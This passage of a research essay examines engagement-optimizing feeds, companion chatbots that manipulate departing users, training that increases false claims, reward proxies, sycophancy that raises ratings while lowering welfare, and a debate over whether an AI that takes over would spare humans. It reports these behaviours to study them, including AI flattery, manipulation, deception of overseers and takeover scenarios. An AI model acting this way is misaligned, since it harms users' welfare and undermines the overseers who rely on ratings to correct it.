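*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each post, including reposting, replying, watching a video and lingering for at least two minutes. The algorithm gives each prediction a weight. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) notes that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

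Suppose a feed scores each post by adding the probability that the user will like it to 27 times the probability that the user will reply. This formula doesn't measure whether the user is glad to see the post. To use invented probabilities, a friend's holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154. A post insulting the user's political party, with a 2% chance of each, scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.56. The feed ranks the insult above the photo, although the user is five times as likely to like the photo.

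### Matching people's tastes or changing them

A recommender can raise engagement by finding posts that suit people as they are, or by showing posts that change people so that later posts hold their attention more easily. Which method works better can depend on how far ahead the system optimizes.

Suppose a user responds to 30% of gardening posts, however many they see. They respond to 20% of angry political posts at first, but each one they see raises that rate by 5 percentage points, up to 60%.

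| Posts shown | Expected responses, gardening only | Expected responses, politics only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.20 |

A recommender that considered only the next post would keep choosing gardening, but one that maximized responses over ten posts would choose politics, making the user angrier. By the end, the user would behave as if they had always preferred politics.

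Optimizing a feed only for the next post doesn't fully protect people. If engineers A/B test two feeds over several weeks, a version that happens to make people more reactive could win even if it wasn't designed to change them.

The incentive to change people is easy to demonstrate in theory, but there is little evidence that real feeds change people in lasting ways. Milli and colleagues point to research on Facebook and Instagram that found ranking had no significant effect on hostility between political camps after two weeks to three months. That research could not capture slower effects, such as people learning to write the kind of post that the algorithm promotes. Feeds also influence whom people follow, since people tend to follow accounts they have seen there.

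### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023 Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like each one. They also described the author's emotions and their own.

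The table shows the difference between the algorithm's choices and the most recent posts in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied.

| What participants reported | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political posts only | +0.75 |
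| Author's hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feeling angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feeling happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the posts the algorithm chose, which made them a little happier as well as angrier. So engagement tracked what people wanted to some extent. But this was a low bar, because the algorithm was compared with a list of recent posts that weren't selected for quality. The algorithm did worse than that list on political posts. Even so, Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked feed.

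Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 posts by what each person said they wanted. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing posts written by the reader's political opponents and posts attacking the reader's own side. Hostility toward the opponents stayed about the same. What people say they want is therefore another imperfect proxy, and some people may give the answer they think they ought to give.

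The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They also judged every post, while people scrolling through a feed skip many.

Epstein and colleagues ran a newer audit with 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts with 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these with the values each user reported. On a scale from −1 to 1, users' values correlated on average at 0.30 with posts from the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with what the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

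The posts that people liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue, and X gives replies a lot of weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which users object to a post, the algorithm shows them more like it, and they object again. They have not tested this causally, and their data on individual behavior covers only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, X could fix part of the problem by giving replies less weight while still using engagement.

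### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends, romantic partners or confidants. Most of them earn more from advertising, subscriptions or purchases if people stay longer. Some users say goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app, which lets the software detect exactly when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined three sets of conversations and found that people said goodbye in between 12% and 23% of them, and more often in long ones.

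The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye, with GPT-4o playing the user and saying it was leaving after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were emotionally manipulative. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

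To test whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the study. Each participant then sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
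| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea not to abandon it | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages in response to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many stayed out of politeness. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, and again didn't increase enjoyment.

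This study separates engagement from benefit more clearly than the Twitter audits do, because people stayed longer without enjoying it more. But the goodbyes were partly artificial, since participants were told to say goodbye once their required time was up, and not all of them had decided to leave. They were also talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, and the extra time averaged less than two minutes. Nobody measured how months of such replies would affect someone attached to the chatbot.

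In a final study, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it. On a 100-point scale, the neutral farewell scored 46, the restraint 74 and the plea 70. The hint scored 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell. A company that tracked both viewing time and cancellations could therefore drop the tactics that people find offensive and keep the hint, which keeps them in the app longest.

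De Freitas and colleagues don't know where the tactics come from. Developers might have asked for them, or training on engagement might have produced them. A chatbot that pleads with a departing user might also be imitating characters in romantic fiction. Earlier research by De Freitas and others found that AI companions reduce loneliness, largely because people feel heard, so a long conversation can be good for a lonely person as well as profitable for the company.

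### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training for commercial success can produce such behavior. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 members of the public, who explained their reactions and chose the version they preferred.

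The researchers trained the models in two ways. The first method trained them to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained them to predict what each audience member would think of the two versions. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false claims and other harmful content, and human evaluators validated its judgments. The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean that the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

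| Task and model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior increased for both models. In the human check, people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), which suggests such training could be commercially useful.

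The figures in the abstract sound more dramatic than these. It reports the rise in disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts as a 188.6% increase. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

It is also unclear whether the false claims won over the audience. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches increased by more than half, but its win rate barely changed. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Training on an audience's choices can evidently make a model less honest, but the audience doesn't always reward dishonesty.

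### When a reward counts a means as an end

An optimizer can end up far from people's interests even when its measure tracks them fairly well. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which provided the earlier example of an agent that stays at an intermediate goal, shows that a small error in the measure can be enough to cause this.

The example has three states, which one can think of as waiting, a chore and a payoff. Waiting is worth 0 to the person, the chore −1 and the payoff a large number, say 100. An agent that tries to leave the waiting state rarely succeeds, say 1% of the time, and then reaches the chore. From there it can stay or go on to the payoff, which leads back to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them waiting, and is worth 100 − 1 = 99 in total, or about 0.97 per step.

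Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the chore a reward of 5 instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True value per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the chore to the payoff each time | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays at the chore permanently | −1 | 5 |

The agent can collect the payoff only once in 102 steps, so it scores highest on the proxy by staying at the chore, which is the worst possible outcome for the person. With these numbers, any chore reward above about 0.99 would cause this.

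Such errors arise easily when a system learns from people's choices, because people choose things partly for their consequences. In the paper's example, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream for her health, and an AI assistant might conclude that she enjoys vegetables. The paper proves that a common method of learning rewards can make this mistake systematically. It also describes an agent that learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The agent stayed on the top rung of a ladder that the player has to climb to reach a key.

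A setting is vulnerable when people can't often repeat the thing they really want, but can easily repeat some step toward it that is worth little in itself. Apps that compete for attention often meet both conditions. People may open an app to arrange an evening with friends, find an answer or feel less alone. Once they succeed, they put the phone down, perhaps for a long time, but they can scroll or chat for hours without getting any closer. The paper's example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward whenever a patient briefly resists a compulsion. A cured patient stops coming, so the therapist could earn more reward by prompting short periods of resistance forever.

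A companion app for lonely people has the same structure. Conversation can help someone gain the confidence to make friends, but a person with friends has less time for the app. If the app's reward counts minutes of conversation, the reward is highest when the user never makes friends. This is a cruder error than the one in the three-state example because the reward leaves out friendships, and optimizing a proxy tends to harm whatever it omits.

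The comparison has limits. The paper proves its main theorem only for the three-state example and leaves a general version to future work. Attention also isn't always a means to something else. When someone watches a comedy for pleasure, the watching is what they came for, and another half hour may be worth as much to them as the first.

Companies can also measure whether people come back over months, which should expose a feed that leaves them miserable. Milli and colleagues report that experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. But in the cases the paper describes, someone who leaves because the app has solved their problem looks much the same in retention data as someone who leaves in disgust.

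### What the law covers

Older consumer law already applies to some of these designs. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells fit the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns (designs that undermine consumers' autonomy) and the European Union AI Act's language on manipulative techniques. The claim about the AI Act is harder to establish, because the Act bans these techniques only when they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to, and an extra minute of conversation is unlikely to qualify by itself.

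Governments have also begun to address companion chatbots directly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they assess their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. A California law passed the same year requires companion chatbots to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026.

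### The three questions, and whose goal it is

An engagement goal is about people in the sense that someone has to click, watch or reply. But a recommender counts actions by accounts, so a program that clicked all day would raise its score just as a person would. The goal also covers only a narrow part of people's lives. Calling it concern, even distorted concern, is a looser use of the word than applying it to an AI whose goal is for people to be happy or safe.

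A recommender could reach a high score without harming anyone if harmless posts held people's attention equally well. It would favor an insult over a holiday photo only because the insult brings more replies. But the goal has no natural stopping point short of all the time people have. At that extreme, the loss of sleep, work and friends would be part of the state the system aims at, since a person who is always watching has no time for them.

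The harm is easier to classify at ordinary levels. A reader's anger is instrumental because it is a means of getting a reply. A lasting dislike of political opponents is incidental if it doesn't raise the engagement score, but instrumental if it makes the reader easier to provoke next time. When a chatbot talks someone out of leaving, overriding their wish to go is instrumental because it keeps their attention, while the sleep they lose is incidental.

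The classification changes if the goal is the company's rather than the recommender's. Engagement is the recommender's final goal, in the thin sense that its formula contains nothing else, but for the company it is a means to revenue. If advertisers guaranteed the same payments whatever users did, the company would have no financial reason to hold anyone's attention, while the recommender would keep ranking posts by replies until someone changed the formula. If the goal is the company's, the harm to users is a by-product of pursuing revenue, or a means to it, and needs no special category.

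A feed's formula doesn't represent what people disapprove of, but the company can learn about their disapproval from surveys and decide how much weight to give it. The company is therefore responsible for keeping the distorted goal in the recommender. By contrast, even when a language model represents what people disapprove of, developers have no reliable way to include this in its target, as Dragan argued in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024).

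Companion apps are harder to judge because outsiders don't know whether anyone chose the manipulative replies. If developers wrote them into the instructions, the chatbot is carrying out the company's goal. If training on engagement produced them, the chatbot may have acquired its own goal, or only a habit. If the chatbot learned them from fiction, there may be no goal behind them, although a company that notices how well they work and keeps them has adopted one.

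## Why satisfied users do not show that a system is safe

Companies judge chatbots, feeds and companion apps largely by how users respond to them. Under this satisfaction-based oversight, a system passes if its users or raters are pleased with it. This is useful because users know things about their own lives that no inspector does, and they quickly notice when a system is rude, unhelpful or wrong about something they can check.

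User feedback will also usually expose a system that is indifferent or hostile to people. An indifferent AI neglects people whenever its other goals give it a reason to, and neglected people complain. People complain even faster about an AI that sets out to hurt them. Either kind could keep its ratings up by pretending to be helpful, as Bostrom's AI does until its programmers can no longer stop it. But its overseers could look for signs that it is hiding its real goal, for example by testing whether it behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.

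An AI that aims at people's satisfaction passes the same check without hiding anything from its overseers. It may lie to users, but it has no reason to conceal its goal from overseers who are measuring how well it achieves it. If harmful methods please people more than harmless ones, its ratings will rise as the harm grows. In the extreme case, if Williamson's humanoids operated on everyone who objected to them, a survey taken afterwards would find no dissatisfied users.

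### How a rating can rise while welfare falls

Suppose a chatbot has time to give each user ten units of help or flattery (all numbers here are invented). Each unit of honest help adds 1.0 to both the user's rating of the chatbot and the user's welfare. Each unit of flattery adds 1.2 to the rating but lowers welfare by 0.5.

| Units of honest help | Units of flattery | Rating | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
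| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 10.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 11.6 | −2 |
| 0 | 10 | 12 | −5 |

Without flattery, the rating measures welfare exactly. Overseers who had seen only chatbots like those in the first three rows would have good reason to trust it, and would be right to use it to withdraw the one that neglects its users. Once the chatbot starts to replace help with flattery, the rating keeps rising while welfare falls. Ten units of flattery get a rating of 12, while ten units of honest help get 10, but the flattery leaves the user worse off than having no chatbot. Overseers who chose between versions by how much users liked them, as OpenAI partly did before its April 2025 update, would release the most harmful one.

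The example assumes that flattery both earns higher ratings than honest help and leaves people worse off. If flattery added only 0.9 to the rating, the chatbot would do best by giving only honest help, and overseers could safely rely on ratings. The argument therefore depends on how real people respond to flattery.

### Higher ratings for worse advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their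 own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers measured willingness to repair the relationship by averaging participants' answers about apologizing, doing something to make things better, and changing something about themselves. The table shows how many points higher or lower the answers were after approval than after disapproval.

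| Participants' answers | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of coming back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

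Approval made people surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated it more highly than disapproval and were more inclined to seek it again. In real disputes, approval made people about 25% surer they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and these effects were larger in imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologized or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval.

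Skepticism did little to protect people from an AI's influence. In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from an AI trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but it influenced their view of the dispute just as much. Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't significantly change this influence either.

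Asking users whether a chatbot was fair, instead of how good it was, would not have shown an overseer which chatbot was flattering them. Participants said they had more confidence in the integrity of an approving chatbot. An earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that people called the chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often when it approved as when it disapproved.

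The experiments, however, compare approval with condemnation rather than with balanced advice. In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may arise because people dislike being condemned, and users might have rated a tactful but candid chatbot higher. The researchers left out a neutral condition because people tended to take neutral replies as approval.

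The third experiment also leaves unclear how much harm approval did, because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was at fault. Some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves, and others may have been wrongly persuaded to apologize. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the forum had already judged them, but participants had nothing at stake. All three experiments measured intentions immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered.

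Even so, the experiments support the first assumption fairly well. People rated the quality of approving replies about 9% to 15% higher, a smaller gain than the 20% in the invented example. But a system trained to maximize ratings would still favor approving replies even if the gain were only 1%.

### What Claude's users approved of

Evidence from ordinary use is less conclusive but covers far more people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Several of them worked at Anthropic. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

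A transcript rarely shows what someone really values or what they do after the conversation, so the researchers looked for conversations with the *potential* to disempower someone. They had another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate that potential from none to severe. The rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Form | What happens in the conversation | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
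| Reality distortion potential | It could lead the user to false beliefs, as when Claude confirms that ordinary events prove a conspiracy against them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | The user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over personal decisions or actions, such as having Claude write every message to a romantic interest | About 1 in 6,000 |

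Each severe form therefore occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher proportion of thumbs-ups than average, for all three forms and consistently across subjects. Such conversations also became more common in this sample during the year, although the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

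These data are observational, so they can't show that disempowering replies caused the higher ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful answers. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

A more basic objection is that some users may want to defer. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be delighted to have Claude write them, and may be no worse off. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others is often harmless, and Anthropic emphasizes that users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts. When a user has only deferred willingly, a high rating may be accurate. The researchers measured potential for harm, and we can't tell from a rating whether the harm occurred.

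This defense is weakest for false beliefs, since few people who ask whether they are being followed want to be misled about it. In some conversations, users appeared to have accepted a false belief that Claude encouraged, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. These conversations received more thumbs-ups than average. The users probably thought they had learned something important.

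### A trained preference model did not solve the problem

Developers often use ratings indirectly, through a preference model that scores the chatbot's answers during training. This model can also learn from more careful comparisons than a thumbs-up, so it might give low scores to disempowering answers even if users like them.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, such as a user asking Claude to make a moral judgment for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which answers were disempowering. The researchers then looked at what happened when the preference model chose the best answer from increasingly large groups.

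Disempowering answers became neither much rarer nor much more common as the preference model had more answers to choose from. They would have become rarer if it had consistently penalized them, and more common if it had favored them. The preference model did better than one might have expected from the thumbs-up data, but it didn't reliably steer Claude away from such answers.

The test was artificial because the researchers had picked prompts especially likely to produce disempowering replies. The judge also sometimes treated two answers with the same advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained to satisfy that judge might learn to add the phrase and keep giving the same advice.

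### Changing people's minds and earning good ratings

The worked example treats users' tastes as fixed, but a persuasive chatbot could also change them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how effective such persuasion can be, using four experiments that covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again.

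In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The most persuasive human group, elite debaters who had practiced against the AI, moved it by 9.7 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

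People also liked the AI better than the fundraisers. They found its arguments stronger, felt they had learned more from it, and considered it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. They also thought it made more use of every persuasive technique the researchers asked about. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these uniformly high ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, in which case an AI can get better ratings by persuading people.

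The experiments weren't designed to test this, so they don't prove it. In one, the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Its effect on opinion fell by 4.2 points. On 100-point scales, its ratings for argument strength and for how much people learned each fell by almost 12 points, and its rating for enjoyment fell by 6.4. Persuasion and ratings fell together, but the shorter, slower messages could have reduced each of them separately.

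The evidence on accuracy is more troubling for anyone who relies on user ratings. The AI persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. When more of the AI's claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship). False claims also contributed as much as true ones to participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. An overseer who rewarded a chatbot for being rated informative would therefore have rewarded false claims as well as true ones.

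The researchers had told the AI to change people's minds. Nobody has shown that a chatbot trained only for satisfaction would learn the same strategy, though nothing in its goal would rule it out. For example, the chatbot could persuade a user that friends who disagree with them are jealous, and its own agreement would then please the user more.

### Judging by later reactions

Ratings might be more reliable if developers collected them later, when people have had time to see how the advice turned out. The persuasion study gives some reason for optimism. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations about policy, and among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the charity experiment, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Someone asked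 to rate the conversation by then would mostly have returned to their earlier views.

In the worked example, suppose that users who later see through the flattery lower their rating for each unit from 1.2 to −0.5, which is its true effect on their welfare. If half of them see through it, flattery receives an average rating of 0.35 per unit, well below the 1.0 for honest help. Flattery would be rated above honest help only if more than 88% of users remained convinced. Delayed ratings could therefore remove much of the incentive to flatter users indiscriminately. However, the chatbots trained on simulated feedback learned to recognize vulnerable users. A chatbot that could similarly recognize the users most likely to stay convinced could still raise its ratings by flattering only them.

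However, the persuasion study followed people after brief conversations. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may never have several months away from it for its influence to fade. Training a system on delayed ratings would also reward it for changing people in ways that last until the survey. And if the system has permanently changed what a person believes or wants, waiting longer doesn't help, because their ratings will still reflect the change.

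Developers could look for regret instead. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or suggested to partners, former partners or relatives, and many senders later regretted it. One summary quotes remarks such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that a user's actions or value judgments had been distorted received fewer thumbs-ups than average. This is partly true by definition, since the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify such cases. But these conversations show that some people tell a chatbot when its advice has gone wrong.

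Regret is a poor guide to false beliefs, because most users who had adopted them went on believing them. In the main sample, signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, while signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018%. A search for regret would therefore miss much of the distorted belief, which was the more common problem. People can also regret good advice that turned out badly, or regret bad advice without telling the chatbot.

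As with a delayed rating, a person can regret a result only if they still hold some standard by which it looks bad. Sledge no longer remembers opposing the humanoids, so he feels no regret. Something similar but less extreme could happen to someone whose chatbot has taught them to see every lost friendship as proof of their integrity.

### Judgment by experts and outsiders

An expert reviewer, such as a therapist, can notice from a transcript that a chatbot is strengthening a user's delusion, even if the user is grateful. The reviewer's judgment can stay reliable when the user has changed, as long as it is based on the transcript and other evidence rather than mainly on the user's own account in an interview.

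Experts can read only a tiny fraction of the conversations, so Sharma and colleagues used an AI to rate them and checked its ratings against human ones. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case could be rated mild or severe and still meet that standard. The AI also came from the same family of models as the chatbot it was assessing, so the two may miss some of the same problems.

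Experts may also disagree with users about what matters. A doctor can say that a medical claim is false, but has no special authority over whether someone should forgive a brother. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their own values, and that an AI that substitutes its judgment for theirs risks disempowering them, even if the aim is good. An expert who decided what every user should value would create the same risk.

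A chatbot trained on experts' ratings would have an incentive to please experts, just as Cotra's imagined AI learns to exploit its evaluators' mistakes. Knowledge makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. In the persuasion study, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. The experts would be better protected if they checked claims independently and the developers kept some of their judgments out of training.

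People outside the conversation can also help judge whether a system is safe, especially those the conversation affects. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues used outsiders' judgments to measure sycophancy in 11 models. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The readers found fault even though they had only the poster's version of events, and a partner or friend could add the other side.

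Outsiders can be biased too. Cheng and colleagues caution that the forum reflects the norms of a particular population, and their experiments included only people in the United States. A community might condemn someone for leaving an abusive marriage or an oppressive religion, even though a chatbot that supported the decision had helped them. Consulting a partner or friend about private conversations would also require the user's permission, and the people most influenced by a chatbot may be the least willing to give it.

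When a system has changed its user, outsiders can judge it reliably only if it hasn't changed them too. That is a reasonable assumption for a small companion app but less so for a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. If such a chatbot gradually made everyone more accepting of flattery, a panel of ordinary people asked to judge it would become more accepting too. Developers could reduce this risk by including people on the panel who don't use the system, or by repeating old test cases to see whether the panel's standards have changed.

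They could also record users' own standards in advance. Before relying on a chatbot for advice, a person might say which friendships they want to keep and which decisions they want to make themselves. Someone else could later compare this record with what happened, even if the person had permanently changed. But a person whom an AI talked out of a conspiracy theory might have listed that theory among the beliefs they never wanted to lose, so someone would still have to judge whether a change was an improvement.

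## An AI that cares about people a little, or in the wrong way

The happiness maximizer, the overprotective guardian and the feed that maximizes attention each have one main goal, which concerns people. An AI could instead mostly want other things, such as energy or knowledge, and care about people only slightly. If it took control of the world, it might still spare them, since doing so would take very few of its resources. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Nate Soares argued about this in online comments in 2023. They started with whether an AI would care about people at all, but much of their disagreement was about how it would care.

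### What it would cost to spare people

The exchange began under a post in which Soares explained why he thought a powerful AI would kill everyone. Christiano thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, which he considered unacceptable, but he objected to talk of near-certain death. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, because expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI by closer to a month than a year.

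A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend much more than that on many minor goals, including treating fictional characters well. When so few resources are at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival would outweigh them. He therefore thought an indifferent AI killing people for resources was less likely than three other disasters. Rival AIs could destroy the human habitat while fighting each other, a weak AI could kill people to win, or an AI could have preferences that conflict with human survival.

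Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that is truly indifferent to people. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he would not count replacing people with an optimized imitation as sparing them.

### Kindness and pseudokindness

The argument resumed under a later post, in which Soares said that caring about all kinds of beings is a human value, not something every intelligent mind arrives at. Christiano's narrower objection was that people care a little about what weaker creatures want, even those with no power to reward or punish them. He called this "kindness" and measured it by the share of resources an agent would spend on helping weak agents get what they want. He put the human share above a millionth. Soares and Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90% confident that an AI's share would be below a trillionth, and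 he asked what could make humans so unusual.

One possible answer is that a single example proves little, because every species may assume that others share its quirks. Christiano replied that any species, kind or not, would ask whether the powerful AI it was about to build would spare it, so humans didn't pick out kindness just because they happen to have it.

Yudkowsky instead argued that human kindness came from a series of accidents, such as the need to trade favors and the use of empathy to predict other people. Christiano thought a long list of causes supported his side. If ten separate factors each add a little kindness, other minds will probably have some factors of their own, and the total should vary less than if one accident decided everything. For AIs, he suggested learning to imitate people and doing well in training by being kind to them. But having many factors helps only if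 they produce kindness and not just kind behavior, and whether training gives AIs such factors was part of the dispute.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped people while they were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, and this continued training could remove kindness that a less thorough process would leave in place. He thought this would happen only if kindness put the AI at a disadvantage in training.

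Soares accepted that a trillionth of an AI's resources could give people now alive a decent chance of an enjoyable future, if the AI spent it on fulfilling their preferences in precisely the right way. He called this disposition "pseudokindness", because "kindness" suggested too much, and argued that most ways of defining it would go badly. For example, an AI might grant people's wishes, and all but the most careful people would ruin themselves with theirs. An AI that wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. An AI could also go by what people say they want, what their behavior suggests they want, or what they would want if they were wiser and knew more. Soares thought the last option was right, but saw no reason to expect an AI to choose it.

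He also doubted that humans themselves are pseudokind. He guessed that if people met a young alien civilization, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than fulfill its desires or leave it alone. Another commenter questioned the human example on different grounds. He loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but he would not mind a future without chickens.

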